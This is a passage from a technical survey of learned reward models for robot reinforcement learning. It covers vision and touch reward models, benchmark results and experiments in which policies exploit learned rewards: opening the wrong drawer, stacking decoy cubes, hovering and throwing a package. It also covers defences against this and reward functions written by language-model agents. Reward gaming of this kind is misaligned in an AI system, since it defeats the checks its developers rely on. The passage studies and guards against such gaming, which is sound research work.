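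Both groups then used their models to train real robots. In Lee and colleagues' trials, reinforcement learning with the larger RoboReward model raised the success rate from 5% to 50% at moving a toy and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. The same algorithm reached 75% and 90% when a person gave the rewards, and 10% and 45% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

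Using Robometer, Liang and colleagues raised an existing policy's success rate on a one-stage task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% using the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, the policy reached 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. They attribute much of the difference to RoboReward often giving the maximum reward for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. RoboReward's altered instructions were supposed to prevent this kind of error, so the artificial failures evidently don't cover everything a real robot does.

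### Robo-Dopamine

Robo-Dopamine, whose shaping formula appeared earlier, is designed for precise tasks. Tan and colleagues trained its reward model on about 3,400 hours of video from real robots, simulations and people. Annotators marked the key moments in each video, such as the end of a grasp, and the program divided progress equally among the segments between them. In the demonstration with the 4-second search, reaching the rim, finding the hole and pushing the peg in would each count for a third of the progress, however long they took, but images within the search would still look alike.

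The model compares a "before" state with an "after" state. It doesn't predict the plain change in progress between them. Its label, called a hop, divides a gain by the distance still to go, and a loss by the distance already covered:

H = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / (1 − Φ_before) for a gain

H = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / Φ_before for a loss

Moving from 0.8 to 0.9 is a hop of 0.5 because the robot has covered half the remaining distance, while moving from 0.1 to 0.2 is a hop of only 0.11. Moving back from 0.8 to 0.6 is a hop of −0.25. Small movements near the end of the task get large labels, which should suit insertion.

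The hop also prevents the estimates from running out of range. If the robot is at 0.8 and the model overestimates a gain of 0.1 as 0.25, simply adding it gives an impossible 1.05. With hops, the new estimate is 0.8 + (1 − 0.8)H, which can't exceed 1 as long as H doesn't. Errors still accumulate over a long attempt, however, so Tan and colleagues average three estimates:

- **Incremental.** The previous estimate plus the latest hop, which picks up small changes but drifts.
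- **From the start.** The hop from the first image to the current one, which doesn't drift.
- **From the goal.** The hop back from an image of the finished task, which is most sensitive near completion.

If the three estimates are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60, the fused estimate is 0.75. On three real tasks, success averaged 85.0% with the fused estimate, 70.0% with only the incremental estimate, 65.7% with only the estimate from the start and 62.5% with only the estimate from the goal. An optional check gives an update less weight when the estimates from the start and the goal disagree, as they tend to in unfamiliar scenes.

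Each state includes synchronised images from several cameras, including one on the wrist. A second view can show whether a peg is in the hole when the hand blocks the first, and could also have exposed the gripper that only appeared to be grasping its object. To test completion judgements, Tan and colleagues recorded 60 attempts each at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. A third succeeded, a third partly succeeded and a third failed.

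| Model | Correct out of 180 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine, several cameras | 167 | 92.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine, one camera | 151 | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 | 151 | 83.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146 | 81.1% |

Tan and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Gemini often classified near misses as successes. With one camera, their own model did no better than GPT-5, so its specialised training gave it an advantage here only when combined with the extra camera views.

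In a test by Li and colleagues, Robo-Dopamine did much worse on precise tasks than it had on stacking blocks and folding shirts. On attempts collected while training policies for the precise tasks, it recognised 29 of 30 successes but only 8 of 30 failures. Robometer recognised all 30 successes but only 6 of the failures. Li and colleagues were comparing these models with their own method, which classified all 60 attempts correctly, and each model used somewhat different training data. Even so, errors this large would be serious. If a policy succeeded in 10 of 100 attempts, Robo-Dopamine would, at these rates, mark about 10 successes and 66 failures as complete, so nearly nine in ten completion rewards would go to failures.

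### What Robo-Dopamine's robot results show

For each new task, Tan and colleagues adapted the reward model with one human demonstration, then trained policies with a person available to intervene. Without the adaptation, average success on the three tasks fell from 85.0% to 63.2%, because the model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones.

| Training | Eight real tasks | Ten simulated tasks |
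|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 50 demonstrations | 9.8% | 31.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, sparse reward | 68.0% | 79.9% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 95.2% | 81.0% |

The improvement on real robots is large, but the reward may not account for all of it, because the sparse-reward baseline in those experiments, ConRFT, uses a different learning algorithm. In simulation, the final success rates were almost the same, but Robo-Dopamine learned faster, taking 395 attempts to reach 80% of its final success rate, compared with 560 for the sparse reward.

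The policies also worked fairly well when conditions changed. One inserted a square part in 19 of 20 trials under the original conditions, and in 15 or 16 of 20 when the researchers changed the object, the layout or the background.

The clearest evidence about the reward itself is the earlier result that success fell from 85.0% to 41.3% without the shaping formula. But the completion reward comes from the same model as the progress estimate, so the guarantee from shaping applies only to completion as that model estimates it. An engineer could avoid this by using the images only to estimate progress and detecting completion with a separate measurement, such as the depth calculated from the arm's joints.

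### What a camera cannot measure

Image resolution is one limit on how precisely a reward learned from images can judge insertion. HIL-SERL crops its images and shrinks them to 128 by 128 pixels. If the cropped area is 100 mm wide, each pixel covers 0.78 mm, which is more than the 0.5 mm clearance of the 8 mm peg. Seen from the side, a peg that stops 1 mm short differs from a seated one by little more than a pixel. Cropping to 30 mm makes the same gap about four pixels wide but leaves hardly anything else in view. From directly above, the difference in depth is hard to see with either crop.

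Higher resolution wouldn't reveal contact force or hidden damage, such as a scratch inside the socket or a bent pin behind a connector. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct information about contact force or grasp stability, and that it may miss failures from these causes until they become visible. They also note that it doesn't predict whether a state is dangerous, and suggest adding a separate output trained on safety labels.

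People comparing two videos can't see force either, and may well prefer the faster insertion even if it was more violent. The engineer could show a force reading beside each video, but the reward model would also need that reading as an input. Otherwise it would be trained to predict people's choices from images that don't show the forces that influenced them.

### Adding touch

*TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on touch instead of images. A sensor on each of the gripper's two fingers records how its surface deforms, and a network like ReWiND's predicts progress from the sequence of readings. The training labels rise over time for successful demonstrations, fall for rewound ones, and stay at zero for failed ones.

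In one successful gear assembly, the visual reward rose quickly and then levelled off when the hand reached the gear, so it gave no guidance for the contact that followed. The touch reward kept rising until the task was complete. It also worked better in new locations. When the researchers moved the parts, the gap between the visual model's scores for successes and failures shrank from 0.5 to 0.1, even though it had trained on several positions. The touch model still separated successes from failures after training on only one position.

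In simulation, adding the touch reward raised the success rate for threading a nut from 34% to 56%. On a real robot, it raised the success rate for picking up a cube from 37% to 97%. With a real peg, success rose by 45 percentage points for picking it up but only 10 for inserting it, so touch seems to have helped more with grasping than with insertion.

*Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026) uses two separate models to choose among a robot's possible actions while the robot is running. The visual model checks whether a peg is heading for the hole named in the instruction, and the tactile model assesses the insertion. The robot needs both because a peg in the wrong hole could feel just like one in the right hole.

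TaRL also doesn't penalize force, despite using touch. The program divides each sequence by its largest deformation before passing it to the network. This helps the model apply to new objects, but it removes information about the absolute size of the force. If deformation is proportional to force, two insertions with the same pattern, one peaking at 5 N and the other at 50 N, produce identical inputs and therefore identical rewards.

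On the peg task, Wu and colleagues add 0.175 times the estimated progress to the reward at every step, rather than using the progress as a potential. A robot that holds the peg at an estimated progress of 0.8 for 100 steps collects 14 points from this term, so whether it would get a higher total reward by finishing the task depends on the rest of the reward.

For the peg, the simplest remedy is to leave force out of the learned model, measure it with a sensor at the wrist, and subtract a penalty like FORGE's from the learned reward. The engineer then has to reset the penalty's weight to suit the new reward's scale. In the earlier example, where an insertion was worth 50 points, a weight of 0.2 subtracted 13.5 points for one second at 12 N. Robo-Dopamine gives only 1 point for completion, so the same push would cancel the reward for more than 13 insertions, and the robot would probably learn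 to stay away from the rim. Dividing the weight by 50, to 0.004, restores the original balance. The scale of a reward learned from comparisons depends on how consistently people chose, so the engineer would have to recheck the weight after every retraining.

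## What happens when a policy is trained against a learned reward

Researchers usually test a reward model on videos collected before policy training starts. Training then changes which videos the model scores, because the policy repeats whatever scored well, including behaviour that scored well by mistake. Such behaviour can become the main thing the policy does, even if it was rare in the test videos.

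Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts to insert the 8 mm peg. It inserts the peg in 100 attempts and misses in 895. In the other 5, the peg ends up standing behind the socket, where it looks inserted in the camera image. A reward model that misclassifies only those 5 is 99.5% accurate. But standing the peg behind the socket is easier than inserting it, so the policy may learn to do that every time. The same reward model would then classify every attempt as a success, although the true success rate would be zero.

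*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and separates them by use. When engineers use a reward model to select demonstrations or rank finished policies, its errors tend to average out. When the model supplies the training reward, one small region of wrongly high scores can make the model useless, because training pushes the policy towards such regions.

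Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the difference in return between the best possible policy and the trained policy. In the peg example, the prediction error is half a percent, but the regret is as large as possible.

The reward model's accuracy still matters. Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks with reward models of varying quality, from an untuned model to a fully trained one. The reward models' accuracy on held-out episodes correlated strongly with the policies' final performance (r = 0.83). This is a good reason to reject an inaccurate reward model, but the experiment measured only how often the policies succeeded, not what they did when they failed.

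### Rising reward with no success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on a nut-assembly task, using an off-the-shelf vision-language model as the only source of reward. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the arm never completed the task. The model often predicted success too early, such as when the arm had only picked up the nut, so finishing the assembly added little reward.

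The reward can also depend on how the engineer words the instruction. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) showed models the same robot video with several instructions that meant the same thing. In one case, the video received 1 out of 5 with "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 with "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The full test has 2,390 videos and 21,673 paraphrases.

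The table gives results for the hardest paraphrases, which turn a description of an action into a description of its result, or the reverse. A contradiction means one paraphrase scored 1 or 2 and another scored 4 or 5. The last column comes from a separate test in which each model picked the best of 20 recorded attempts at a task.

| Model | Average error | Videos with a contradiction | True score of the chosen attempt |
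|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.97 | 60.7% | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.02 | 30.0% | 3.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 16.4% | 3.98 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.45 | 11.4% | 3.96 |

Random choice would have scored 3.16 and perfect choice 4.56. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same average error, but one of them chose barely better than chance. RoboReward has some advantage because the videos come from its own benchmark. These general-purpose models are no longer the latest, but larger models tended to give contradictory answers more often in the two model families that Jeung and colleagues compared by size. Explicit reasoning helped some models and hurt others.

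A training run normally keeps one instruction throughout, so the policy wouldn't receive contradictory rewards for the same behaviour. However, which failures earn a reward may depend on an arbitrary choice of wording. Averaging the scores over several paraphrases reduces this problem but requires more queries. Jeung and colleagues also trained a small model with a penalty on the variance of its scores across paraphrases, and contradictions fell from 20.0% to 5.7%. The model's average error also fell by nearly two thirds, so some of the improvement probably came from training on progress labels rather than from the penalty.

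### Opening the wrong drawer

Measuring true success would reveal the nut-assembly failure immediately. In the CriticHack experiments, published in October 2026, Luo and colleagues found a failure that this measurement does not reveal, because true success rises at the same time.

The main task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. In a wrong-object failure, the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name. Here that meant opening the upper drawer more than 20 mm further without completing the task. The simulator measured both drawers, so the outcome labels didn't depend on the reward model.

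The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test executions and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it against different rewards, with 5,040 episodes per run. As a control, they trained some copies on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over three to five runs.

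| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

It is fairly clear that the learned rewards caused the large rise in wrong-object failures, because the task, starting policy and training method were the same in every row and the control showed no such rise. Some successful executions also pulled the upper drawer open. Including those executions, the share that disturbed that drawer rose by 15.7 percentage points under Robometer and 5.0 under the simulator's measurement.

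The same policies, trained entirely in simulation, behaved similarly on a physical Franka arm in 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training against Robometer, and to 10.0% after training on the simulator's measurement. The 14-point difference between the two trained policies has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measurement.

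### How a good accuracy figure hid the problem

Before training, Robometer was reasonably good at telling the starting policy's successes from its failures. Its AUROC was .850, which means that a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But against wrong-object failures alone, its AUROC was .539, barely above the .5 expected by chance.

The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, in which the robot mostly achieved little. Robometer separated successes from those with an AUROC of .914, so

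(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been .759, because the large number of easy cases hides the result on the hard ones.

Luo and colleagues also rescored a larger set of videos after changing only the instruction. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell close to zero. With "open the top drawer", executions that opened the middle drawer averaged .747, while those that opened the top one averaged .602. Robometer's scores evidently reflected the kind of task in the instruction, but not which drawer it named. RoboReward made the same mistake.

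### Which outcomes become more common

Training raised successes and wrong-object failures together even though successes scored slightly higher. A standard result about training with a penalty for change explains why. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces execution τ, π(τ) the probability after training, and r(τ) the score. The training objective is to maximise

Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log(π(τ) / π₀(τ))

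The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies match and grows as they move apart. The weight β sets how costly it is to move. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a Lagrange multiplier μ for that condition and sets the derivative with respect to each π(τ) to zero:

r(τ) − β log(π(τ) / π₀(τ)) − β − μ = 0

Solving for π(τ) gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β) / Z

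where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy under this objective is therefore the starting policy with each execution reweighted by the exponential of its score.

To apply this to the drawer, give every execution the average score for its type of outcome and set β to 1.

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | Share × e^score | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 0.326 | 23% |
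| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | .61 | 0.260 | 18% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | .18 | 0.822 | 58% |

The products add up to 1.408, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The first two outcomes become more common and the third becomes less common. With a strong penalty on change, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all executions, here .32. Wrong-object failures can therefore become more common even if they score lower than successes, as long as they outscore the many attempts that made no progress.

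A smaller β lets the policy change more. At β = 0.1, the shares become 61%, 37% and 2%. The gap between .64 and .61 starts to matter only when β is very small. At β = 0.01, successes would make up 96%.

Real scores, however, vary within each type of outcome, so strong optimisation favours the executions with the highest scores. Luo and colleagues repeated the drawer study with a different starting policy and layout, and 13 of the 16 executions with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures. In a more restricted experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen network. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop large enough that an engineer would notice it.

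The formula only approximates the main experiments, which limited the size of each update instead of applying this exact penalty. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's actual executions until the average score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures, while the measured changes over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. Reweighting can't account for new behaviour that the policy learns during training.

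### Predicting which cube the robot will stack

The stacking experiments were a stricter test, since Luo and colleagues made their predictions before training. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, because half of its demonstrations had stacked the decoy. Stacking the decoy was therefore the alternative to stacking the target, so the relevant comparison was between the scores of those two outcomes.

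Robometer happened to give higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second position. Decoy stacks were predicted to increase only where this bias favoured the decoy.

| Target's position | Decoy | Score, target stacked | Score, decoy stacked | Predicted rise? | Decoy stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | .55 | .67 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | .73 | .52 | No | 18% → 0% |
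| First | Near-red or blue | .67 | .67 or .17 | No | 18% → 0% |

In the third case, the policy learned one choice of position for both decoys, and the blue decoy's low score made it favour the target. Training on true success eliminated decoy stacks in all three cases. The same reward model was harmless or very harmful depending on where the cubes stood, so a good result in one layout is weak evidence of a good result in another.

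### A check before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's executions, which makes it a cheap test:

1. Run the starting policy on the evaluation scenes.
2. Label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every execution with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the executions they could replace.

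This check took 120 to 512 executions, at most a tenth of a training run. Its prediction was right in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made it before training in seven of them. They also scored the starting policy's trials on the physical robot. Wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials, but there were only 10 wrong-object failures and 13 successes.

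In step 4, someone has to decide which executions to compare. The drawer comparison included all of them and the cube comparison included only successful stacks, but the choice may be less obvious in a cluttered kitchen. The check also covers only failures that people have thought to label and that the starting policy already produces.

The same arithmetic should apply to other failures that look like progress, though the experiments didn't test any. Suppose 100 attempts to insert a peg include 20 successes that score .9, 10 jammed pegs that score .8 because they look seated, and 70 misses that score .1. Successes and jammed pegs both score above the average of .33, so training should make both more common.

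Training more cautiously does not solve the problem. From the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points a quarter of the way through training and by 3.8 points at the end. Comparing scores under two instructions also failed. When Luo and colleagues subtracted the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction, wrong-object failures usually scored higher than successes.

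### Putting the other objects back

Wrong-object failures earn their score from the wrong object's movement, so the repair hides that movement from Robometer. After each simulated execution, the program takes the eight moments that Robometer scores, returns every object the instruction didn't name to its starting pose, and renders the images again. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, and the instruction didn't name that drawer, the new images show the robot beside a cabinet where nothing has moved. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27.

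Training against this re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same changes as training against the simulator's measurement produced. In the stacking layout where Robometer had done the most harm, success rose from 19% to 82% and decoy stacks disappeared. On the physical arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

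Two control experiments support the explanation. Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, and neither did a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. The starting policy had moved another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training under the rule cut successes to 25.

The method needs a simulator that can restore and edit past states, so it can't score training on a physical robot. It also hides side effects from the reward model. If the arm knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the program stands the glass up again before the reward model scores the scene, so the engineer would need a separate penalty for the damage. The method would help with a robot that inserts the wrong peg, but not with one that jams the right peg, because that peg is the object named in the task and would still look properly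 seated.

### Rewarding only confident progress

Other defences try to withhold reward when the model is unsure. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, start from a video of one successful demonstration, cut into short overlapping clips. A network compares the robot's latest five frames with every clip and finds the best match, j. If π_j is how far through the demonstration that clip comes, g the strength of the match and δ_j a threshold, the estimated progress p is

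p_t = π_j if g ≥ δ_j and π_j > p_{t−1}, and p_{t−1} otherwise

The robot earns 1 point whenever the estimate p rises. Because p never falls, the robot earns nothing by hovering or bobbing up and down, but it also keeps its points if it drops the peg. The reward doesn't depend on how much p rises, so a policy that passes through ten clips one at a time earns ten times as much as one that skips straight to the tenth.

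In one pair of cloth-folding attempts, the failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one. Without the confidence threshold, it received about 1.9 times as much. Under the same scoring rule, four other models, including Robometer and Robo-Dopamine, gave the failed attempt 82% to 97% of the successful one's reward.

The results on real robots cover more ground. The table gives successes out of 30 after 90 training attempts.

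| Task | Before training | Success-only reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

On the handover task, Robometer's frequent but unreliable rewards worked worse than a plain success signal. RARM did best on all four tasks, but these figures don't show what its policies did when they failed. In simulation, every method also received the true success signal, which would have limited the harm from a bad progress estimate.

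### Checking for disagreement

For Robo-Dopamine's optional check on unfamiliar scenes, Tan and colleagues divide the gap between the progress estimates from the start and from the goal by their average to get D, then multiply each update by

w = e^(−αD²)

With α set to 10 for illustration, estimates of .80 and .78 give a weight of .99, while .80 and .60 give .44. If both estimates are .90 for the wrong drawer, the weight is 1 and the check has no effect. This could easily happen because both estimates come from the same network. The published comparisons test how the estimates are combined, but not this check.

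An ensemble asks several separately trained reward models and lowers the reward where they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of doing this for language models are special or approximate cases of one formula:

r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here E is the average over the possible scores r, and β is the penalty weight from the KL objective. If three models give scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, a very large β gives their mean, 0.7. A β of 0.1 gives 0.41, and a β close to zero gives the minimum, 0.3.

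An ensemble does not protect against an error that its members share. On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average score of .64 and wrong-object failures .61, while RoboReward gave both .95, so disagreement between the two models' scores would have been a poor warning. Conservative training can also increase reward exploitation. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on fixed data exploited their reward more during later online training.

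### Using demonstrations and labels

The remedy that Gumbsch and colleagues propose for their nut-assembly failure leaves the reward model alone and rewrites its instruction. A second vision-language model looks at a few demonstrations and at the first model's mistakes, then suggests a new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it raises

true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

This measure gives nearly all the weight to avoiding false successes. In a can pick-and-place task, rewording the instruction cut the false positive rate on three demonstrations from 26.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of true successes recognised from 100% to 68.8%. The new wording scores 1.007, only slightly above the 1.000 that an instruction always producing the answer "no" would score. The search can get stuck on such an instruction, so the method runs the search ten times and keeps the best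 result.

The rewritten instructions describe what the finished task should look like, sometimes incorrectly. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because that matched how the model interpreted the image. The rewritten instructions still raised success rates by up to 40 percentage points on simulated tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 episodes was 20 points higher than with the original instruction, and similar to the rate when training with a hand-written success test.

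All of the negative examples, however, were segments of successful demonstrations from before the task was complete. They would teach the model not to reward a robot for just picking up the nut, but they include no wrong objects or jammed pegs.

Labelled failures can fill that gap. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 drawer executions labelled by the simulator, some of them from policies that had already been trained against a learned reward. When they trained their second starting policy with this classifier as the only reward, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. Training the same policy against Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's worked no better than using the classifier alone, so Robometer added nothing once those labels were available. For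 the peg, an engineer could collect similar labels by measuring the insertion depth in a few hundred attempts, including some by policies that have already begun to exploit the reward model.

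## Rewards written by engineers, language models and coding agents

Published work usually shows only the reward that its designers kept. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had used trial and error to design their latest reward. In this process, an engineer writes a formula, trains a policy, looks at the result and adjusts the formula. Language models and coding agents now follow much the same process and make some of the same mistakes.

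### Tuning a reward to one learner

Trial and error can produce a reward that works well with one learning algorithm and badly with another. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

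They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score the agents built up during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.07, close to the 0 expected if they were unrelated. Two learning rates gave a tau of 0.11. They also compared four learning algorithms in pairs on a set of 107 rewards written by people, and the highest tau was 0.25.

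The score covers the whole of training, so a reward that leads slowly to a good policy scores poorly. An engineer who cares only about the final policy might find more agreement. Still, the result is a reason for caution about experiments that remove one part of a method. If researchers tune a reward for a policy with force readings and then remove the readings, some of the drop in success may come from a reward that no longer suits the learner.

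### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, design a reward for this grid in an hour-long session. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the true score alone, but 97% of the participants added other terms, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task for at least some placements of the food and water. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy placements, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

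The main cause of the wrong rewards was that people judged each state by itself, as 83% of them did. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These look like reasonable marks, but an agent standing at the water can drink at every step and collect 0.3 each time. Suppose the food is nine steps away. On a lucky trip, the agent walks there without getting thirsty, eats for about ten steps and walks back thirsty and hungry:

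9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7

That is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, so the agent does better by staying at the water and never eating.

The closeness reward that made the peg hover above its hole is an example of the same habit. Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards accumulating.

### Asking for a goal instead

People could avoid this arithmetic by stating only what should be true at the end. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested both approaches on people recruited online, most of whom had never taken an AI course. In the main study, 15 people watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They then specified each behaviour both as a goal, by picking the facts that should hold at the end, and as a reward, by filling in a table of points for taking a certain action while a certain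 fact was true. A reward counted as correct if the best behaviour under it matched the video.

| Study | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Main study, 15 people, three tasks | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also showed facts becoming false, 5 people, three tasks | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts alone, 15 people, one task | 67% | 67% |

People writing goals most often made the mistake of including an intermediate step. For example, they listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" as part of the goal, although the robot had put the suitcase down by the end. Once the videos made such changes obvious, the difference between goals and rewards disappeared.

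Another 15 people predicted behaviour from a finished specification by choosing one of three videos. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards. But writing rewards took 1.8 times as long as writing goals, and 87% of the people who wrote both found goals easier.

Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and even in the follow-up studies about a third of the answers were wrong. The forms also listed all six or seven relevant facts, so nobody had to think of a missing one. Thinking of the missing fact is the hard part for the peg, because a person can correctly fill in a form about position and depth without mentioning force.

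### How a language model writes a reward

A language model can turn an ordinary instruction into reward code. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2023, made the following cycle well known:

1. An engineer gives the model a task description and the simulator's code.
2. The model writes several candidate reward functions.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
4. The program sends back the success rates and the average value of each reward term.
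5. The model revises the best candidate, and the cycle repeats.

Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, tried to manage with a single pass. In their system, ARCHIE, a person describes the task along with the conditions for success and failure. GPT-4 then writes both the reward and the success test. To stop a badly weighted term from dominating, the system fixes the form of the reward:

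r = Σₖ rₖ + R Φ

R = 10 T max(Σ positive rₖ, 1)

The language model writes the terms rₖ, Φ is 1 when the task is solved and 0 otherwise, and T is the maximum number of steps in an episode. If the positive terms are at their highest at the moment of success, the bonus R is at least ten times the total reward the robot could have collected before then. In the hovering example, with 200 steps, the bonus would be at least 2,000 points, compared with 180 for hovering.

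A bonus this large also makes a force penalty almost irrelevant. With FORGE's 15 steps a second and 10-second limit, R is at least 1,500. The one-second push at 12 N would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by only 0.9 percentage points, compared with the 27 points needed earlier.

Turcato and colleagues tested ARCHIE on ten simulated tasks for a two-armed ABB robot, including stacking cubes, lifting a vial and putting a pen through a roll of tape. Policies trained on its rewards learned all ten tasks, most of them with high success rates. Policies trained on rewards based purely on distance learned only a few, and control programs written directly by GPT-4 solved none. They also ran some of the policies on the physical robot but published videos instead of success rates.

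They also printed all ten rewards, so readers can check them. In one task, the robot lowers a vial into a centrifuge. The attempt should succeed if the vial is at or below 8 cm and both fingers still hold it, and fail if the robot drops the vial or moves it more than 4 cm sideways. The printed success test negates the failure condition twice, which reverses it. The test therefore accepts a low vial only if the robot has dropped it or moved it too far, and rejects a correct insertion. This may be a printing error, since the code that ran could have been different. The mistake is easy to miss when reading the code, but running the test on a correctly inserted vial would reveal it immediately.

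### Looking at what the policy does

A success rate can also fail to show that a policy ignores part of its instruction. A simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. A policy trained on a reward from Eureka threw the package to the target instead. Eureka's feedback is numerical, so the model revising the reward could not detect the throw.

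RDA, the agent described earlier that detected a robot hovering near a charger socket, adds images to the feedback. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to split each instruction into subtasks and write several rewards. After each round of training, the model uses images of the trained policies' attempts to score every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, gives its reasons, and rewrites the reward to correct the failures it found.

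In the package task, an early reward produced complete success, but the humanoid leaned on the box with its torso. The model detected the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. The robot then earned little for moving the box with only one hand or neither.

The 16 test tasks were 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and 4 for the humanoid. To measure how well the policies followed their instructions, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate videos on a five-point scale, then converted the ratings to scores between 0 and 1.

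| Reward | Tabletop, instructions followed | Tabletop, success | Humanoid, instructions followed | Humanoid, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, written by people | 0.68 | 74% | 0.25 | 8% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | slightly above 42% |
| RDA | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |

On the tabletop tasks, numerical feedback alone was nearly enough. The visual analysis mattered more for the humanoid, where Eureka and RDA succeeded about equally often but differed greatly in how well they followed instructions. A further experiment on the charger and package tasks supports this explanation, since adding the visual analysis to an improved version of Eureka raised the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 55% to 83%.

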